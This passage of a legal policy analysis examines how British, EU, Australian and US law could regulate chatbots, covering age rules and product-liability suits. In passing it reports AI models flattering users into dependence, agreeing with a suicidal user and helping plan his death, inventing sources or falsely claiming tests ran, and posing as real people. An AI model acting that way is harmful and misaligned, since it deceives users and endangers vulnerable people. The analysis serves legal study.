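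The Act still partly covered the standalone Grok. Rei-Anderson notes that xAI allowed it to generate pornography, which triggers the duty to check ages, and Ofcom was still examining whether xAI's checks were good enough. But even a perfect age check would not stop an adult from making a fake nude picture of a colleague.

According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom has since set aside the part of the case about duties specific to children, without making findings on it, and is still gathering evidence on the rest.

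Rei-Anderson objects to calling the gap a loophole, because the whole Act is about limiting the spread of content and a private chatbot spreads nothing. Drawing lessons from Grok also requires care, because it became notorious through misuse, when people asked for the images. A law that ministers design in response to Grok will naturally focus on what a chatbot can be made to produce, and may pay little attention to what it does when nobody asked for anything harmful.

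### What ministers have promised and proposed

In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the gap. In the UK government press release *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), ministers pledged to "move fast" and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's illegal content duties.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), the power is in a new section 216A. Ministers may use it to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. An "AI service" is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, even in part, according to Osborne Clarke's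 *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), so the term covers practically every assistant on the market.

A second law passed on the same day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers require a service to keep children away from the whole product or particular features, or to limit their time on it. Ministers announced their plans on 15 June and gave details on 17 July. According to Griffiths, the plans include a ban on social media for under-16s, a bar on under-16s using harmful functions of other services such as games, and default restrictions on those functions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Under-18s would also lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Some of the rules should take effect from spring 2027. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds that Britain will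 require chatbots to make under-18s take breaks.

Ministers had made no regulations under section 216A by 8 December 2026, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want views on how, not whether, to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and regulations will follow later that year. The government had promised to move fast, but the change will take at least a year. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, had predicted in February that it would not be simple, because the Act's rules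 suit social media and search, and chatbots would probably need their own.

The proposals cover many kinds of product. DCMS includes image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf", which means agents. The News International describes the scope as user-facing services, and if the regulations keep to that, a model that a developer is still testing in-house would not be covered. The duties would address only one kind of harm, illegal content, such as child abuse images, fraud, terrorist material and encouragement of suicide. The plan would not regulate how a chatbot talks to adults. Separate rules for children on breaks and sexualised bots do affect design, but they restrict access and time, and would leave the model's behaviour during permitted use largely unchanged.

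### Whether a content duty can reach flattery or deception

Under the proposed duties, a developer would have to assess the risk that its service produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. A learned tendency, such as flattery, would matter to Ofcom only if it led to an illegal answer.

A duty to reduce the risk of illegal content can sometimes reach sycophancy indirectly, even if the statute never defines the word. Suppose a model tends to agree with whatever the user believes, and it agrees with a suicidal man that he has nothing to live for and helps him plan his death. If that answer counts as illegal content, the developer has to reduce the risk of similar answers. A word filter might catch some of them, but a developer that took the duty seriously would also look for the cause and try to train the model to disagree.

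But if a model spends three months telling someone that his business plan is brilliant and his friends are jealous, until he quits his job and stops seeing them, the duty never applies, because no message in the conversation is illegal. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, a study of companion chatbot rules, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue that the harms from these chatbots rarely come from isolated statements and usually build up gradually through the relationship. Similarly, a model that invents a source, or falsely reports that it has run a test, has misled the user, but there is probably no offence unless the lie forms part of a fraud.

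Even in the suicide example, a chatbot's output may not be illegal content under the Act. A company deciding whether content is illegal has to consider the mental element of the offence, which is the intention or knowledge that the crime requires. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England only if the person intends to encourage it. Taylor Wessing finds that the Act doesn't settle whether a chatbot can have the necessary state of mind, or whether the law could attribute one to its provider or user. A provision on bots makes clear that automated content can amount to an offence, but the firm reads it as dealing with the act and not the intention. This may explain why DCMS lists encouragement of suicide among the illegal content it wants to stop, while Stephenson Harwood treats chatbot output of that kind as legal. Unless the new regulations specify whose intention counts, or remove the requirement,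 a developer could argue that its model's encouragement of suicide was not illegal content.

The children's duties already extend to legal content that harms children, but ministers are proposing to apply only the illegal content duties to the new category. Even if the children's duties applied, they concern content, so if a conversation was harmful because of its length, a lawyer would still have to identify something harmful in its text.

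Ofcom's codes were also written for uploaded content. Hash matching finds copies of known images, but a chatbot generates each reply afresh. The Crime and Policing Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, but in a private chat there may be nothing public to remove. The requirement to reassess risks before a significant change to a service transfers much better, and retraining the model or giving it a new memory feature should count as such a change. That would address the weakness in the Children's Code assessments, which describe a product on one date, but would still leave open what the developer has to test for.

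Detecting harm can also intrude on users' privacy. DCMS observes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, and that regulators struggle to see the harm. Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to watch for illegal replies could push companies into monitoring individual conversations. Some already do this. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities" and the company suspended it, but did not alert the Canadian authorities before the account's owner carried out a school shooting. Developers can learn a good deal about a tendency such as flattery without reading anyone's messages, by running long test conversations with simulated users. Ofcom could recommend such tests in a code, as long as the underlying duty covered what they measure.

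British law contains one example of a rule that targets a tool rather than the content users see. The Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make or supply an image generator for child sexual abuse material, so prosecutors can act before anyone sees an image. But the offence covers tools "made or adapted" for that use, so a general assistant with weak safeguards would probably fall outside it.

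### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to regulating design. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include the spread of illegal content and foreseeable harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors check each company's compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

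An assistant that made large numbers of people dependent on it would fit that description even if it wrote nothing illegal. On its wording, the DSA could therefore cover widespread sycophancy in a way that the British Act cannot. The DSA is less suited to rare failures, because a model that goes badly wrong for a few hundred people out of many millions may not look like a systemic risk.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated ChatGPT, and the DSA has no specific category for it. An online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, which an ordinary chat does not do. ChatGPT is closer to a search engine, which the DSA defines as returning results "in any format". But if the designation were limited to ChatGPT's search function, the duties would cover answers that draw on the web and perhaps not the rest of the conversation, as in Britain.

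The Commission's first big case about a chatbot has come through a social network. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* reports that the EU announced an investigation into X and Grok in late January 2026, a couple of weeks after Ofcom. X was already a designated platform, so the Commission could treat Grok as one of the platform's risks. That approach does not help with an assistant that has no platform attached. (The EU AI Act regulates the underlying models separately.)

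### Australia's code and its duty of care bill

Australia already has enforceable rules that cover chatbots. Industry drafted them as a code under Australia's Online Safety Act, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, approved the code and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues explain that the provider of a generative AI service must assess the risk that the service will produce restricted material, such as self-harm content, instructions for violence or explicit sexual content. A high-risk service must introduce age checks and monitor how well they work. A medium-risk service can choose between age checks and safeguards on its output, which it must test and update regularly. Providers must also handle complaints and report on their compliance every year.

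The Australian code goes beyond British law in two ways. It applies to systems based on what they can generate, whether or not they have web search or a sharing button. It also covers sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Rei-Anderson asks how a site like Hugging Face could assess the risk of every model it hosts. The Australian code gives such sites more manageable duties. They must offer a way to complain, report to the regulator, and enforce terms that require their customers to obey Australian law.

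Fraser and colleagues think this code is the most balanced of the regimes they compare, which also include the New York and California laws and OpenAI's own policies. (The paper discloses that Ciriello holds an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner.) Yet they find that few of its measures address the relationship between chatbot and user. The code is strong on paperwork and on what the model must not write, but has little on dependence. They want the regulator to fill this gap by using its power to issue guidance.

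A bill now before the Australian Parliament would create a digital duty of care. The government outlined its plans for the duty in July as part of its AI policy, and Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities* describes them as requiring AI companies to build in safety by design. The lower house then passed an amendment proposed by the independent MP Kate Chaney and supported by the government. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment extends the definition of harmful material and conduct to include chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and to encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Services would have to protect children from them, though children could still use AI chatbots.

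This is the closest any of these statutes comes to naming a disposition as the harm. But the amendment protects only children, and the word "designed" could be a problem for the same reason intention is a problem in Britain. The amendment plainly covers a companion app that scripts its characters to beg users to stay, but it may not cover a general assistant that learned to do the same in training.

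The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows how much of the argument is about wording. It examines the clarity of the general standard, the definitions of harm, and whether to deem certain design features harmful. The bill's provisions on research access also cover "sock puppet" identities, which are accounts in the name of an invented user. For chatbots, these might be more useful than another written assessment, because a tester who poses as a lonely 14-year-old for three weeks can observe behaviour that the ICO had only read about in the Snap case.

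### The argument over an open-ended duty

The United States has no federal equivalent. The Kids Online Safety Act was still a bill in late July 2026. So was Senator Marsha Blackburn's separate TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a duty of care for chatbots. In the Tech Policy Press essay *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) urges Congress to enact such a duty. She is policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

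Nonnecke argues mainly that a statute could require developers to look for foreseeable risks to children in advance, install safeguards and keep watching for new harms, whereas a negligence suit comes only after somebody has been hurt. To the complaint that this would crush small companies, she replies that the standard is reasonableness, and that what is reasonable differs for a start-up and for OpenAI. She also points out that safety law did not destroy the car or toy industries.

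Those comparisons support her argument less than she suggests. They are good evidence that safety rules and a thriving industry can coexist, but weaker evidence for a general duty of care. American car safety law works largely through detailed technical standards, and the five-star ratings she praises depend on crash tests that every manufacturer can repeat. There is no agreed test of this kind for emotional dependence on chatbots.

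Fraser and colleagues want a broader duty that would require companion chatbot providers to act in their users' best interests as well as take reasonable care. They argue that a company that profits from people's reliance on it has power over them and should owe them more in return, as trustees and employers do. They also argue that a list of banned outputs or features can never cover every way a company can use that reliance. They would keep specific rules for known dangers, but following those rules would not prove that a provider had met its duty.

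An open-ended duty has an advantage for learned behaviour because it would apply as soon as a harm became foreseeable, even if the statute did not list it. No legislator writing in 2023 would have listed sycophancy as a hazard, and the next troublesome tendency may not have a name yet. The duty would protect adults too, and it would cover a general assistant if the statute defined providers widely enough. It would also cover the three months of flattery that the British duties miss.

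One obvious objection to a duty of care is that it is too vague. Smith, writing about social media, argues that people subject to a statute should be able to tell beforehand, with reasonable certainty, what they must do to comply. He considers this a basic requirement of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights. It protects users as well as companies, because a provider that is unsure what the law requires will remove lawful speech to be safe. An AI assistant under a vague duty might similarly refuse to discuss suicide, or answer every sad remark with a helpline number, which could leave a lonely user worse off even if it satisfied the lawyers.

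Fava makes almost the opposite complaint. He thinks the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive, and that laws which set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them would go out of date more slowly. This is sometimes an argument against regulating chatbots under the Act, but hardly one against an open-ended duty, which is among the least prescriptive kinds of law. Britain has tried to satisfy both sides. According to Fraser and colleagues, it set out to create a broad duty of care, came under pressure to specify what the duty required, and ended up with "risk regulation by another name", a set of fairly specific rules that protect any company that follows them. Smith expects the cycle between flexibility and prescription to continue.

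Most of the disagreement is about what compliance with a code should prove. If compliance is a complete defence, developers get certainty, but any model tendency the code's drafters did not anticipate goes unregulated until the next revision. Ofcom must consult, gather evidence and consider human rights before it changes a code, while developers release new models every few months. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, the duty can cover new tendencies before the code is revised, but a developer may learn that it fell short only when a regulator or court says so.

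The second arrangement seems better suited to model behaviour that developers do not expect, provided that the duty applies to the developer's conduct and not the model's. A developer cannot guarantee that a model will never flatter anyone, but it can test for flattery in long conversations before release, record the results, and respond when the results or the complaints are bad. A regulator can describe those steps clearly enough to meet much of Smith's objection. The best-interests part of Fraser and colleagues' proposal is harder to define, because users disagree about what is good for them. When OpenAI and Replika made their products less emotionally engaging, some users protested that they had lost someone they cared about.

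## App-store and operating-system age rules

Some laws that protect teenagers from chatbots, including California's companion-chatbot law, apply in full only when the chatbot's operator knows the user's age, so an operator that never asks can say it didn't know. App-store and operating-system laws require companies such as Apple and Google, which run the accounts people use to install apps, to find out users' ages.

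### How a 15-year-old installs an assistant in Texas

When a 15-year-old in Texas opens an app-store account to get ChatGPT, the state's *App Store Accountability Act* requires the store to verify her age by a "commercially reasonable method." The store must also assign her to one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.

Because she is a minor, the store must link her account to a parent's or guardian's account. It must check that this person is an adult and has legal authority to make decisions for her. The second check is harder, since a 19-year-old cousin would pass the first.

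When she tries to download the app, the store asks the parent for consent. It must explain the app's age rating, what personal data the app collects and how the developer protects it. The act forbids blanket consent, so the parent must approve each app individually and separately approve any paid subscription bought through it. Crisis hotlines and some exam apps are exempt.

The store then lets OpenAI see her age band and whether her parent has agreed. OpenAI must have a system that checks both. It may use the data to enforce age limits, comply with other laws or set safety defaults, and it must delete the data after the check. Having checked her age band, OpenAI could hardly argue that it believed she was an adult.

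The Texas act does not regulate a chatbot's conversations with its users. It permits developers to use age data for safety features but does not require those features, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), lists "appropriate safety features" among the things developers must implement under these laws. OpenAI could therefore comply without having a teenage version of ChatGPT.

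### The other laws and where they stand

The Texas act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 a federal judge in Austin blocked it as a likely violation of the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it from 28 May and published its reasons a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Two of the three judges found that Texas was likely to win because the act at most regulates commercial speech. Their order keeps the act enforceable only while the appeal lasts. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The Fifth Circuit had heard the appeal itself by early August, and Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, writes that the outcome depends on how the law defines an app store.

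| Law | Status | Reach | Parental consent | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Enforceable since late May 2026, pending appeal | Phones and tablets | Each download and purchase | State, with some private suits |
| Utah | Main duties from 6 May 2027 | Phones and tablets | Downloads, purchases and many pre-installed apps | Private suits only |
| Louisiana | From 1 July 2027 | Also apps for other connected devices | Much as in Utah | Attorney general only |
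| California | From 1 January 2027 | Phones, tablets and computers | None | Attorney general only |
| Federal bill | Not law | Stores with at least 5 million US users | Every app and in-app purchase | Federal Trade Commission |

Utah passed the first of these acts in 2025 and has since weakened it. According to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, private suits are now the only means of enforcement, and a constitutional challenge ended because there was no longer a state enforcer to sue. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) let a harmed minor or parent recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But the statute's wording lets them sue only over a short list of prohibited acts, such as enforcing terms of service against a minor without parental consent, misleading the parent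 or sharing age data. A store that failed to check ages would break the act, but it isn't obvious that anyone could sue over that failure alone.

Louisiana's governor signed a one-year delay of the state's app-store accountability law on 15 May 2026, according to Alston Privacy's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027*. Alabama enacted a similar law in February.

A House subcommittee sent the federal App Store Accountability Act to the full committee on 11 December 2025, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *App Store Accountability Act 2025*. On 29 June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a larger package, the KIDS Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes it as combining several child-safety proposals, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online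 Safety Legislation Passes the House*, reports that the package faces long odds in the Senate, so the app-store rules would be unlikely to become law soon even if the package included them.

### California's signal from the operating system

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires age information to be requested when someone sets up a device. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, and approved amendments in September 2026. Under the amended text, which the newsroom CalMatters publishes on its legislative site, the operating system must ask the account holder for the main user's age or date of birth. For a child's device, the account holder is supposed to be a parent. The operating system then sends one of four age bands to the app store and to any developer whose app the user downloads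 and opens. Devices set up before 2027 must offer the same question by 1 July 2027.

California's law doesn't require parents to approve downloads, as MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* points out, and nobody has to verify the user's age. The law relies on parents to enter their child's age truthfully. If a 15-year-old sets up her own phone and enters 1990 as her birth year, each app will receive a signal that she is an adult. In *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concedes that asking users for a birth date "provides no real verification".

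The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, expects companies to verify ages anyway for fear of penalties, which can reach $7,500 per affected child. That could happen, but companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal, so they have less reason to verify ages than EFF suggests. EFF also describes the law as blocking young people from lawful services, but the amended text does not order this. It directs developers to use the signal to comply with other applicable laws.

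California also differs from Utah on whether a developer can block minors. Utah lets a developer ask the store to stop all minors from downloading its app. Film studios wanted something similar in California, but the committee objected that any developer who did not want the legal work of serving minors could then exclude them. Developers of general-purpose assistants would be tempted to do so, since excluding teenagers is cheaper than testing how the model treats them over months of conversation.

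### What it means to know the user's age

Under the California law, a developer that receives a signal has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. The committee's stated aim was that developers "can't turn a blind eye to children". This rule may be the most useful part of any of these laws for chatbot safety, because an operator whose app receives a "13 to 15" signal can't escape the companion-chatbot law's extra duties by claiming it thought the user was an adult. A family or regulator would not have to search months of messages for clues to the user's age that the company should have noticed.

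The developer must give its own information priority over the age signal if that information is "clear and convincing" evidence of a different age. The statute's examples are ages that an account holder has given the developer, such as the age of a child with a profile on a family account. Chatbot conversations may contain much more evidence of age. A user with an adult signal might mention her tenth-grade homework and then ask for ideas for her sixteenth birthday party. A court would have to decide whether remarks like these are clear and convincing, and whether the developer "has" information that sits unread in a chat log. If the answer to both is yes, the adult signal would give the developer little protection.

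### Store ratings and the calls to remove Grok

Apple and Google also set their own conditions, which apply to apps for adults as well as children and can take effect without a statute or an injury. Apple bases its age ratings, which run from 4+ to 18+, on a questionnaire that developers fill in, and it tells them to account for chatbot features in their answers. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to guard against prohibited output and to let users report offensive material without leaving the app.

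The state laws rely on these private rating systems. In Texas, a developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. Utah doesn't require anyone to create a rating system at all. The ratings may not deserve this trust. The Fifth Circuit quotes a brief in which two child-safety groups say that chatbots have encouraged children towards self-harm, often in apps that stores present as safe for young teenagers. The groups were campaigning for the law, and the court did not test their claim. But it is plausible, because a questionnaire about violence and nudity won't detect a model that agrees with a despairing user.

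The Grok deepfakes drew scrutiny to the app stores' power over AI apps in January 2026. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until X dealt with the problem. Neither company removed either app.

A store can also reject an update or threaten removal in private, so the apps' continued presence does not prove that Apple and Google did nothing. It does show that removal, the strongest sanction, is hard to use. Removing X would have cut off new users who only wanted to read the news, while people could still have made the images on the website. Apple and Google also have conflicts of interest, since Google's Gemini competes with Grok, and xAI had sued Apple in 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT. A store that removes a rival's chatbot can expect to be accused of using safety as a pretext. Although that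 risk does not justify keeping a dangerous app in the store, it is a reason not to leave the decision to two companies.

### When the model changes after approval

An app store reviews the app that a developer submits. With most AI assistants, the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. The age rating and the parent's consent are then based on a description of a model the teenager no longer uses.

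Texas comes closest to dealing with apps that change after a parent has approved them. Developers must notify the store of significant changes, and the store must then ask the parent for consent again. Significant changes include those that materially alter the app's "functionality or user experience", and the Fifth Circuit reads a material change as one that could influence whether a parent lets the child keep using the app. A new model that is much more affectionate towards teenagers should meet that test. But the duty to notify applies to changes in the terms of service or privacy policy, so a developer that retrained a model without changing either document could argue that it owed no notice. The developer must also give notice before making the change, which it can't do for behaviour it discovers only after release.

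Utah's original act had a similar provision on functionality and user experience, but the 2026 amendments deleted it. Parents there will have to consent again if the developer collects new kinds of data, changes the app's rating or content description, or adds advertisements or purchases for the first time. A change in how the assistant interacts with their child will not require new consent unless it alters the rating or description.

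### Reaching the same model without the store

The Texas act requires parental consent for downloads and purchases, so a teenager seems to need no permission to use an assistant that comes with the phone, as Gemini does on many Android phones. Utah and Louisiana also require consent for the first use of many pre-installed apps. However, Utah exempts "core operating system functions", which might include a voice assistant built into the phone.

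She can also open a browser and use the assistant's website. The Texas and Utah acts cover apps on phones and tablets, so they don't apply to that visit. California's law reaches further if she has already installed the app, because the developer's knowledge of her age carries over to its website when she logs in there. If she has never installed it, the developer has no duty to request a signal. An earlier draft of the amendments would have made browsers pass the signal to websites that must check ages under other laws, but the legislature dropped the idea. EFF welcomed that as a protection for anonymous browsing, but it leaves a large gap for chatbots, because an assistant works much the same in a browser as in an app.

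When a minor uses a homework app that sends her questions to another company's model through an API, the app store gives her age band to the app's maker, and the model's developer may never learn it. Utah forbids the app maker to share the store's age data with anyone, and California forbids sharing the signal with third parties for purposes its law does not require. These rules are meant to protect children's privacy, but they could make it harder to protect children in their conversations with the model. Snap uses its own records to determine the age bucket it sends OpenAI for My AI, but a smaller company that had only the store's signal might break the law by passing it on. The smaller company could perhaps instruct the model to use stricter safeguards without mentioning age, although the instruction would often reveal the user's age anyway.

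App-store and operating-system age rules have even less effect on models whose weights can be downloaded. Once a teenager has a model's files on her own computer, she can run it without an account, and no company receives her messages or has any use for an age signal.

Command-line agents such as Claude Code, which programmers install and run by typing commands, fall outside the Texas and Utah acts when they run on a computer. California's law does cover computers, and its broad definition of an app store might include some of the websites from which programmers download such tools. Even then, the age signal would usually show that the user is an adult, which does not affect whether the agent breaks into a supplier's server.

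## Product-liability suits, from social media feeds to chatbots

The design codes, the Online Safety Act and the app-store laws impose duties on companies before anyone gets hurt, whereas a product-liability suit is brought after an injury by the injured person or their family. They don't need a statute that mentions chatbots, and an adult can sue as easily as a child can. These suits are the main remedy American law has offered so far to adults harmed while using ChatGPT.

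### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who sues in negligence has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. She can also sue in strict liability, where the company has to pay if a defect in its product injured her, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Courts developed strict liability because negligence had become hard to prove against factories. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on how California's courts should treat social media, traces the idea to a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor in a case against a Coca-Cola bottler. Traynor argued that manufacturers can guard against dangers the public can't see, and can insure against injuries as a cost of doing business. The argument fits AI developers fairly well, since someone chatting with an assistant can't inspect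 how the company trained it.

The law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects individual items that were made incorrectly, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects every item, because the maker built them all to an unsafe plan. A failure to warn is a defect when the maker does not tell users about a danger they would not realise was there.

California's courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits cases that need no expert, such as a parked car bursting into flames. Under the risk-benefit test, called risk-utility in other states, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer alternative was feasible, available and affordable. Once a plaintiff in California shows that the design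 caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, and expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

### Why plaintiffs sue over features

By late 2023, hundreds of families, along with school districts and more than thirty state attorneys general, had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in federal court. The plaintiffs argued that the platforms were products, while the companies argued that they were services, which product-liability law does not cover. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both "all or nothing" positions and considered each alleged defect separately.

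The court asked whether each feature resembled a physical product in how companies distribute it and people use it. Parental controls are like child-proof locks on medicine bottles, and screen-time limits are like timers and alarms. The court also asked whether the complaint was about the feature itself or about ideas and content. A missing time limit harms a child through the hours she spends on the app, whatever she watches, so the court called that defect "content-agnostic" and treated it as part of a product.

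The distinction between design and content comes partly from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify wild mushrooms. The appeals court held that the printed book could be a product but that the ideas in it could not. A plaintiff who blames the videos she watched therefore has a problem under product law, even before Section 230 or the First Amendment is considered. She has a better chance if she claims that the app gave her parents no way to limit her use.

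This method easily fits a chatbot's memory, parental controls and session limits, because engineers add them around the model and a court could compare them with locks and timers. Sycophancy appears only in the chatbot's words, so a developer can argue that a complaint about it is really about ideas, as in the mushroom case. The plaintiff's best reply is probably that sycophancy is content-agnostic too. A sycophantic model agrees with its user about physics, business plans and suicide alike, and the complaint is about that tendency to agree. This argument seems a reasonable extension of the federal court's approach, but it stretches the comparison with a medicine bottle.

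### What the jury decided in K.G.M.

A month before the federal order, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the parallel cases in California's state courts, ruled differently in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). She found that the platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims to continue. SCOCAblog quotes her comparing the use of product law here to forcing a "four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole.

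*K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first of these cases to reach a jury, was therefore a negligence trial, though many people call it a product-liability case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said the platforms' features had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube. It decided that they had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for the users' wellbeing, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*.

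In Los Angeles Superior Court's signed *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta was "negligent in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether this was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. They gave the same answers in the signed *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They also found that both companies had failed to warn users of a danger that they knew about or should have known about. The forms contradict the account on Exlitem, a legal website, which says that the jurors did not find either company negligent in the design or operation of its platform and blamed them only for failing to warn.

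The forms do not list any features, though, and their questions cover design and operation together. They do not show whether the jurors objected to autoplay, notifications or beauty filters, so other companies can learn little from the verdict about what to change.

Ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, according to Good Morning America (2026), and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. California requires only nine votes in a civil case. The jury awarded $6 million, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud", which the jurors found for both companies. In June, Kuhl refused to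 order a new trial, and Meta has appealed.

In a separate case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under consumer-protection law, so that verdict didn't depend on whether Instagram is a product either. Plaintiffs have since dropped some of the other social media cases and settled others, so juries have decided very few of the thousands of similar suits.

K.G.M. is encouraging for people suing AI companies because it shows that a jury can hold a technology company liable for its design even when the judge has thrown out the product claims. But plaintiffs in a negligence case have to prove that the company was careless, usually from the company's own records, whereas strict liability was meant to remove that burden.

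### Garcia and the first ruling on a chatbot

Sewell Setzer III started using the companion service Character.AI in 2023, soon after he turned 14, and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app's characters had manipulated him, in part by posing as real people. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI replied that product-liability law did not apply because the chatbot is software and not a tangible good.

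Judge Anne Conway disagreed in May 2025. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that Character.AI was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She acknowledged the allegation that conversations had harmed the boy, but reasoned that those conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

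That reasoning could apply too broadly. Almost any harmful conversation is possible only because of how somebody built the app, so on a broad reading the exception for ideas would exclude almost nothing. On a narrow reading, Garcia could sue over features such as weak age checks but not over what the characters said. That reading would cover very little of the behaviour a model learns in training.

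Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) reads the order as a finding that the app is a product as long as the defect lies in its design. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, describes the product question as still open. Both readings are defensible because Conway was ruling on allegations, not evidence. National Law Review records that the court refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order.

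Conway also allowed Garcia to argue that Google had helped Character.AI to distribute a defective product. In 2021, before the founders left Google to start the company, Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew of the defect. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court could not yet consider anything Google later did to correct the problem. This is a fair criticism. The ruling also gives developers a reason not to study their models' dangers, because plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence. Negligence law partly offsets this, since failing to test can itself be careless.

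### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose long conversations with ChatGPT were discussed earlier, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to harm himself and even instructed him in how to do it. Their suit appears to be the first to test whether a general-purpose assistant can be a defective product. In November, lawyers for other families filed seven more suits and asked the California courts to manage them together with the Raines' case.

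Their request appears alongside the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent, through human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", pressure to keep the conversation going, round-the-clock availability and a memory that stored intimate details. It also alleges that the company released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the documents, rightly warns that the request is partisan. Five of the eight cases in the request concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

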